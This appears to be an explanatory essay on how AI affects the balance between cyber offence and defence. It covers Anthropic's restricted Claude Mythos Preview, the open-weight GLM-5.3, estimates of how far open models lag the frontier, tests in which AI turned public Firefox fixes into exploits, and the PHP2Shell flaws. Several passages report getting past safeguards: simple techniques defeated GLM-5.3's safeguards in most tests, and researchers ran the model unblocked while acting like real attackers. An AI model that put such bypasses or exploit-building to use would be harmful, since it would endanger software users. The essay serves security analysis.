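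A follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, adds an economic reason. The more value a new weapon threatens, the more defenders can afford to spend on stopping it. For example, if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any defence that costs less than the carrier.

The argument is useful against anyone who expects a new technology to cause a collapse just because it is powerful, but the historical record is weak evidence about small developers. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths don't measure the balance between offence and defence, since wars in which defence is strong can be long and very deadly, as the First World War was. He also observed that a temporary advantage has often been enough for one society to conquer another permanently,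 and that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600.

Commenters on Tabarrok's essay raised a problem that applies more directly to individuals. Wei Dai noted that somebody who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen has nothing to defend. Gwern added that states could have built far more destructive nuclear weapons but didn't, because they had no sane use for them, so the lack of deaths from such weapons in the data doesn't show that the weapons were impossible. Marcel D thought that the number of people a lone attacker can kill has risen enormously, even if the balance between states has not changed.

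Even in cybersecurity, stability has taken continual effort. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2020, a nearly fivefold increase. Defenders may well keep pace again, provided an affordable defence exists and they have time to deploy it.

Perhaps the best objection came from a commenter called finm, who agreed that nothing need change if attack and defence speed up equally, but pointed out that some defensive steps need people, who don't get much faster. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to exploit a newly discovered flaw, while the defender needs 20 days to write a fix and 7 more for people to approve and install it. The defender finishes 3 days early. If AI makes everything except the human step ten times faster, the attacker needs 3 days and the defender needs 9, so the system is exposed for 6 days. A delay that hardly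 mattered for decades can decide the outcome once everything around it speeds up, and no one could predict this from data collected in those decades. Finm was not sure that this would happen. It depends on how much of the human step AI can take over.

### Why there may be no single balance

So far "the balance" has meant the number of usable flaws, or the days of exposure. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) doubts that any one quantity can represent attack and defence in software as a whole. People use the term for the money each side spends, the damage attackers do, the pressure one country can put on another, or the inconvenience of staying secure. These can move in opposite directions. If stronger attackers lead a government to withdraw a service it cannot protect, successful attacks may not rise, but the public loses the service. Lohn concludes that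 defining a single balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable" and that it is more useful to ask how AI changes particular parts of the contest.

He collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then considered how AI might affect each. A few of them show why a lead at the frontier is worth more in some places than in others:

- Defenders can run large models on their own hardware and give them full information about the network. An attacker's program hiding on the victim's machine has to make do with little memory and computing power, or risk discovery by communicating with a server outside. Here the defender's advantage in resources is real.
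- Some attacks are simple enough to have a practical ceiling, so a better model adds nothing.
- Engineers can prove mathematically that some software has no flaws of a given kind. Even a far more intelligent attacker can't break it directly, and has to go after the assumptions of the proof, such as reliable hardware.

Lohn also gives finm's worry some support. Writing fixes has historically been less of a difficulty than installing them, which often takes much longer, partly because updates sometimes cause outages. He therefore sees more to gain from AI that tests updates than from AI that writes them faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related handicap for defenders in critical sectors, who find AI tools hard to adopt because there are no standard ways to check their quality, while attackers can use whatever works.

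The effects also differ between organisations. A large bank already employs skilled defenders, so automated expertise may help a small water company more. But the small company has to be able to use it, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that lag in this ability. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary, and they are mostly reasoned judgements rather than measurements. His objection to a single verdict doesn't depend on their details, because any claim that defenders are ahead has to specify which defenders, against whom, and at what task.

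### Whom withholding a model delays

A laboratory can influence the contest by deciding who gets its model and when. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this choice with three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it or use a foreign equivalent. Opportunistic attackers have few such options, and their numbers grow when access is easy. Defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many short of resources. The laboratory can keep the model under controlled access, give selected defenders an early copy before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

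Commey distinguishes the gap in capability between well-resourced and constrained actors from the total capability in circulation. Publishing a model narrows the gap and raises the total. Narrowing the gap is good if it brings ordinary defenders closer to state hackers, and bad if it brings opportunistic attackers closer to defenders. Anyone using a relative measure therefore needs to say which two parties it compares. The total still matters when attackers can do harm that no defender can counteract.

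The delays depend on how quickly each group finds an adequate substitute for a withheld model. Each group has a constant chance per year of finding one, and the average wait in the baseline is 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. These values, like all the others in the paper, are assumed. Withholding gives the adversaries an advantage in access if, and only if, they find substitutes faster than defenders do. After one year in the baseline, the adversaries have a 61 per cent chance of having a substitute and the defenders have a 50 per cent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds 0.39 of its value to the adversaries and 0.50 to the defenders.

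Other values reverse the result. If defenders find a substitute in eight months on average and adversaries need five years, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders. Publication can also add more to adversaries who find substitutes quickly, if the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence.

Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full value of a published model because they would otherwise have nothing comparable. The same is true of many small developers, unless someone else publishes an equivalent. Withholding a model therefore delays small developers most, even where it does little to delay a state.

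Commey ranks the policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm and a one-time penalty for publication, because nobody can recall the weights. In the baseline, early access for defenders followed by publication scores highest (−1.067), just ahead of immediate publication with safeguards (−1.112). Controlled access scores −1.459 and publication with minimal restrictions −1.955. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publication with safeguards ranks first in 43.6 per cent, early access for defenders in 31.3, controlled access in 18.3 and minimal restrictions in 6.8. Controlled access ranks first in only 2.5 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 per cent when it is in the highest.

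Those shares depend on the input ranges Commey chooses, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access wins 32.3 per cent of the time with wide ranges and 7.7 per cent with narrow ones. The conditions under which withholding helps or hurts are more informative than the ranking. Withholding helps most when casual misuse would be severe and capable adversaries have no quick substitute, and it hurts when the adversaries already have a substitute and the defenders don't. Commey's example of a defender without access is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which an autonomous agent broke into in July 2026. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real malicious code, so the company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself. The refusals came from safeguards, and the case doesn't show that publishing more models would have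 prevented the break-in.

Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, which fails whenever somebody publishes a strong open-weight model.

The model is also useful for judging a head start. If selected defenders get a model early, they benefit only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before publication. Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders deploy, λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance of success is

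μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With the baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a two-month head start succeeds 32 per cent of the time and a one-year head start 70 per cent. Extending the head start to 1.72 years, the length Commey calculates to be best, raises the success rate only to 72 per cent, because adversaries may find a substitute before defenders deploy, however long publication is delayed. If, on average, defenders take two years to deploy and adversaries take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and an unlimited one succeeds hardly more often.

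## Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, a test of the defenders' head start

Events between April and August 2026 closely resembled the case Commey models. Anthropic gave selected defenders a strong hacking model, and less than five months later a Chinese company published the weights of a model with similar abilities. People have drawn opposite conclusions about how much the early access achieved.

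### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2025 that society should use such intervals, which she calls adaptation buffers, to prepare. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* define a buffer as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and when it becomes widely accessible.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner was replying to people who accept something close to the argument from absolute capability and conclude that governments must stop dangerous AI from spreading. She argues that making the most of the buffer is more realistic and less authoritarian. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a related case earlier, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argued that controlling which systems people build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks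 good uses along with bad ones. They wanted more work on adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given ability at a given level of diffusion.

This proposal draws on both measures. Under it, an ability can be dangerous in itself and small developers will eventually have it, but people can change how dangerous it is. In the earlier numerical example, where small developers reach the catastrophic score of 65 in the third year, adaptation raises the score needed to cause a catastrophe. The buffer is long enough if defenders have raised that score well beyond small developers' reach by then.

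### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company withheld it from commercial release and instead gave it to vetted defenders through a new programme, Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*).

The reason was a jump in the model's ability to write exploits. A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Anthropic had found that its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but very poor at exploiting them. When researchers asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws it had found in part of the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "in a different league" at this task.

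Outside evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same period, was about three months ahead.

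The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tracked 21 notable organisations, where reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, noted that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped Cloudflare's engineers decide which minor bugs to fix.

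It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for the model, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used other AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Its clearest advantage for defenders may have been that it could test whether a suspected flaw was real by trying to exploit it.

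If that is right, the head start protected people indirectly. Defenders searched hard with a model somewhat better than earlier ones at finding flaws, during months when attackers mostly lacked a model that could exploit them. This protection would last only until attackers got a model that was good at writing exploits. The 10,000 figure also counts flaws discovered rather than fixes installed.

### Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3

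Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it ran tests and gave selected security partners access.

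Z.ai presented publishing the model as a way to help defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". It offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, and claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It also acknowledged that it could not control the model once the weights were public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded on 17 August by warning about open-weight models whose hacking skills are close to the best. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. By then the Glasswing partners had had access to Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks.

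Z.ai is a large company. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, put Z.ai's market value at $65 billion in July, on revenue of $105 million in 2025. CAISI also notes that Z.ai was the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. The case is therefore no evidence of how soon a small firm could train such a model. The small developers in this case are the people who download GLM-5.3.

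Running the model takes very little money. At one byte per parameter it takes up 320 gigabytes, which is too much for a home graphics card, but it fits on a server with eight data-centre chips, which rents for $16 an hour at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. In the worked example on training costs, a group with $1 million waited 3.9 years for ability X, while people with a few hundred dollars waited about 20 weeks for something close to Mythos Preview. Renting may also become unnecessary, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less.

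### How far open-weight models trail

Twenty weeks is the gap between two particular releases. Several organisations have tried to measure the usual lag by testing an open-weight model and checking when a closed model, whose weights its developer keeps private, first did as well.

The most detailed public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber capability comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

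AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. A data analyst might manage the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest normally take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. In the second kind, the model had to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by itself. The main network, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs.

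CAISI tested GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, on its own benchmarks and reached a similar estimate. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 with its index of hacking benchmarks, and Barry reported the result in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
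| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | closed frontier as a whole | 6 to 7 months |

AISI treats its network result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell from the test whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could no longer follow a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-guarded company. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight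 models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them, as anyone who downloads one can.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, but extra attempts help much less if the model always gets stuck at the same place than if it sometimes succeeds. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was never at the frontier.

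It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest it is, but Epoch AI's measures of general ability put the lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which suggests a slight widening, if anything. Epoch's figure of six to seven months for hacking is longer than both, but it comes from different benchmarks. The starting date also matters. Counting back six or seven months from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was public, while counting back from October, when Epoch published, gives March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview.

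A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, but Mythos Preview had appeared in between. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench. The test is based on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and a model gets credit for each stage it completes on the way to full control.

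AISI said in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump. Open-weight models soon largely repeated it. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, and in August Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. Z.ai ran its own test, perhaps under easier conditions, but a Japanese government body, the AI Safety Institute at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, later found much the same improvement. It measured GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

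Anyone who planned a head start around the average lag would have had less time than they expected. Z.ai trained its model on the skill that worried defenders, and in two months it closed most of the gap that had opened in April. The next gap could instead last longer than average if the method behind the jump is harder to copy.

All these lags measure the time between public releases. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview before April, so the frontier's true lead was longer than these lags. The extra lead did little for anyone else's security until Anthropic gave defenders the model.

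### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic published its own comparison on 29 September. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits in 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14 per cent). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Fasano and colleagues concluded that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had now reached malicious actors, but that defenders could benefit from them too. They also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were weak.

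Anthropic sells access to its models in competition with Z.ai, so it gains if customers and governments see a free rival as dangerous. The comparison also makes its decision to restrict Mythos Preview look wise. But announcing that a free model has nearly caught up with its own does not obviously make Anthropic look good.

Tests by others put GLM-5.3 somewhat further back. Irregular, a security firm, tested it on 13 simulated attacks with several dependent stages, in which the model had to choose a route, move between machines and recover from failed attempts. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and that the firm had seen the same progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI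 model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leaders.

Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of its runs on Irregular's benchmark, according to figures Epoch AI collected. GLM-5.3 would have averaged 23 per cent across all 13 scenarios even if it had succeeded on every run of the three it solved, and its real average is presumably lower. The comparison is rough and assumes that Irregular tested both models on the same scenarios. The gap fits AISI's tests, where GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long operations.

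Scores on finding flaws are the least informative. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had beaten Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on the CyberGym benchmark, by 84.5 per cent to 83.8. Epoch AI had concluded in June that scores on CyberGym were close to the maximum achievable, so good models will get similar scores. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 was far ahead, with 78.0 per cent to GLM-5.3's 54.4.

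Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code and asking the model to identify them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs the firm examined, memorized code helped the model, which could compare the altered code with the original. Closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between them and GLM-5.3, but it means that such tests overstate how well any model would do on unfamiliar code.

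GLM-5.3 was roughly equal to Mythos Preview at writing a browser exploit and probably worse at carrying out a long attack. By August, defenders also had better models than Mythos Preview. The absolute measure would have shown a large change in danger that month, because anyone could now download an ability that Anthropic had decided in April was too dangerous to sell. The relative measure would have shown a smaller change, because the best defenders were still ahead.

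### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and defends open-weight models, used GLM-5.3 to question the original alarm. In April he had been fairly cautious. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* grants that a Mythos-level open model is a harder case than earlier scares, because the weakness of digital infrastructure is plain to see, whereas fears about GPT-4 had been more hypothetical. By 6 October he was much more confident. His argument ran roughly as follows:

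1. In April, people warned that Mythos Preview would cause mass disruption if it fell into the wrong hands.
2. GLM-5.3 has crossed the same threshold of ability.
3. Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month, and there is little public evidence that much has changed.
4. So if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine.

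Lambert did expect a clear rise in security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in risk. He also said that opponents of open models had in effect predicted that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure, and that this falsifiable prediction looked likely to be wrong.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, looked for predictions of a true disaster after critics told him that nobody had made one. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that attackers would have unknown flaws to exploit in essentially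 all software, and that "it would be chaos". Lambert considers Mowshowitz's version more reasonable.

Wiblin and Mowshowitz were talking about attackers getting Mythos Preview that April, before defenders had used it. Anthropic was warning about later spread, and claimed only that the consequences could be severe. GLM-5.3 arrived after 20 weeks of repairs, so its first weeks did not test Wiblin's and Mowshowitz's more dramatic predictions.

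Lambert published his second essay on 30 October, after a month in which researchers disclosed a run of critical vulnerabilities, including flaws in the web language PHP. Some people had begun to call it "Black October". Lambert still largely stood by what he had written, but he was nervous about it and noted that he is not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive, forced change he now expects in how the industry works with software. He thought the word could suit people who already expected a turbulent period but would seem too mild to everyone else. He also gave more credit to those who had described a new era of instability in measured terms.

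Much of the remaining disagreement is about scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals will use open-weight models to hack people and that the damage may run to billions of dollars. But it says society can see this harm coming and respond to it, unlike a takeover by a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready. By that standard, Lambert could be right about software even if the damage is large. A June column in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, went further and called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It said governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a Mythos-level model on their own computer.

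### What a quiet September can show

Lambert infers what would have happened in April from what happened in September. The difference in timing matters to the conclusion because defenders had spent the months in between looking for exactly the sort of flaw that such a model can exploit.

Two explanations fit the facts. Perhaps a Mythos-level model never gave attackers enough to do unusual damage, or perhaps attackers could have done great damage with one in April, but the repairs prevented it. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone starts out thinking these equally likely, and puts the chance of a quiet September at 95 per cent on the first explanation and 85 per cent on the second. After a quiet September, that person should raise the first explanation only from 50 per cent to about 53, so the quiet month is weak evidence for it.

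The absence of a catastrophe does count against the stronger claim that a model this good at hacking will cause one whatever defenders have done. That claim applies the absolute measure in its strictest form to software, and hardly anyone in this dispute defended it.

There are reasons to think an open release in April would have gone worse. The flaws the Glasswing partners found were still exploitable, and since separate groups with similar tools often find the same bugs, attackers would probably have found some of them. Defenders everywhere would also have had the model, as Zuckerberg would point out, but they would have been repairing software while attackers were already using the model. The curl result is evidence for Lambert's view, since the best-audited software may have had little left for Mythos Preview to find, but most software has been scrutinized far less than curl.

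With the baseline rates in Commey's formula, a defender with a 20-week head start has about a 54 per cent chance of deploying protection in time. Those rates are assumptions and real defenders vary enormously, but 20 weeks was probably not enough for most organisations. The disclosures in October show that serious flaws remained in widely used software six months after Glasswing began. Researchers had newer models by then, so the disclosures don't show that a Mythos-level model would have found those flaws.

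There is little evidence about actual attacks. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. The weights had then been available for less than six weeks, and criminals need time to build a new model into their operations. Attribution is also difficult. When attackers use a closed model, its developer may notice and can publish what it saw. Attackers who run GLM-5.3 on their own server leave the developer no such record, and the victim can't see which model helped to write the code. Researchers do sometimes connect an attack to AI, however. Two weeks before Z.ai released the weights, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had traced an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents.

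Being able to use AI privately may be the larger change for small criminal groups. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds criminal hackers back, and that they would gain from an AI that helps with many tasks and that nobody else can monitor. He imagines a few people supervising teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them. In his view, the danger began with GLM-5.2 in June, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and it would appear as a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which anyone looking for one spectacular attack would miss.

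Comparing targets that benefited from the head start with targets that did not would be more informative. If defenders' repairs explain why attacks have not noticeably increased, attackers using GLM-5.3 should do badly against well-maintained products and much better against organisations that were not part of Glasswing and are slow to install updates. If the model adds little to what attackers could already do, both groups should see about as many attacks as before. No one has published such a comparison, and it would need better records of break-ins than most victims keep.

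People already disagree about how the second group will fare. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Even a well-run product leaves its users exposed until they receive an update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows this with a test in which GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox through flaws that Firefox's developers had already repaired.

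## Attacks on software between the fix and the update

Developers of open-source software repair flaws by changing code that anyone can read. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Mozilla, for example, adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before it ships the version that contains them. Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026), but an attacker who studies the changes may still work out what was wrong.

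The patch gap is a problem for the relative measure, which relies on defenders with stronger systems finding flaws first. Finding a flaw first protects users only once they have the fix, and until then a weaker attacker can use the fix to locate the flaw. In the earlier example, the attacker found 40 of a program's 100 flaws unaided. It might find nearly all of the flaws that the developer had just publicly fixed, and it could still exploit each one on any machine without the update. Defenders who find more flaws also publish more fixes, so a strong defence can temporarily leave users who update slowly worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaws.

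Turning a fix into an exploit used to require scarce experts, so few attackers could use the gap between the fix and the update. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* suggests that AI has largely removed this obstacle. Given 18 recent Firefox fixes, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of them by itself. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits when the company turned off their safeguards.

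A success rate of 8 in 18 can understate the risk, because an attacker can choose among the fixes. If each fix independently gives the attacker that chance, a batch of five yields at least one exploit about 95 per cent of the time.

### GLM-5.3 against Firefox and Chrome

Mythos Preview was available only to selected defenders, so Anthropic's results didn't show what small groups could do. In October 2026, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI ran a similar test with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model one version of Firefox at a time, a few simple tools and the information public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached ordinary users, then left it to decide which changes concerned security and how to use them. An attack counted as successful if it stole a file from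 the computer of someone who had only opened a web page. Such access could expose saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computation. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took about 12 hours.

The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment for the model. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal would not need the offline environment but would probably have to do some experimenting. The $1,000 is therefore the cost of repeating an attack with a method that already works, and a first attack would cost more.

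Every successful attack on the most recent versions relied on a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. Cornelißen notes that GLM-5.3 found this flaw again in every attempt, so the experiment partly measured the model's ability to discover flaws. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect this to make later attacks harder, but they have not shown whether similar attacks would work against the new version.

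That extra flaw may be the most troubling part of the result for the relative view. By Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If it could find the flaw every time, people with stronger models could presumably have found it too, yet the flaw stayed open until Epoch AI reported it. The argument from relative capability depends on defenders using their advantage on the right code, which they may not do.

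Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them as well. This is some evidence that a well-defended product can withstand a trailing model, but Ament and colleagues consider it weak because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded. They point to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose Chinese developer planned to release its weights in early November.

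None of the companies through which the researchers ran GLM-5.3, including Z.ai itself, blocked the work. They had described it as a security exercise, but they say their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's. Fasano and colleagues had found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. Stricter safeguards at these companies would not stop someone who runs the model on their own server.

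The experiment shows that a cheap model that lags behind the leading ones can build the exploit, but it doesn't show how many people would lose files. Lambert notes that a hacker would still have to set up a website and get Firefox users to visit it. Anthropic also says that an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and escape detection. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between offence and defence.

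### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In a real case during the same weeks, the developers of PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October for two flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites. Under the right conditions, the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) gives both a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10.

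The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that funds PHP's development, says in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a developer noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while repairing something an outside audit had found. At the time, nobody could show that an attacker could exploit it. Each proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking older software or requiring changes to many add-ons, and the security team decided by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

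AI-assisted research made the repair urgent. The security firm Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme, and on 11 August it reported an attack that worked with PHP's default settings. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day, another case of independent discovery. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack PHP later in August, and OpenAI reported more in September. Because the danger was no longer theoretical, the Foundation put everyone it had working on security onto the repair, but the release still came 71 days after Calif's report.

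Part of that time went on preparing the companies that run the most servers. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, describes a plan to give the largest web hosts the fixes before the public release. On 20 October, two days before the planned date, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. The developers then released the fixes a day early. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), one of them published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, and governments across Europe started taking servers offline. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a warning from the security company Malwarebytes that sites in maintenance mode that day might be taking precautions against the flaws.

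At least one attacker had started before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempts to 17 October and reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes were released. Whittaker infers that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

By 26 October, researchers in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to exploit the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity confirmed 35 successful break-ins on his decoy servers, whose setup made the attack easier. Nobody had yet publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, withdrew an earlier statement linking the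 flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used PHP2Shell to compromise 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries, and had breached a network connected to the US government. Unit 42's retraction is a reason to be cautious about such early attributions. If the report is right, the flaws seriously harmed a few victims but did not cause the mass attack that many people expected.

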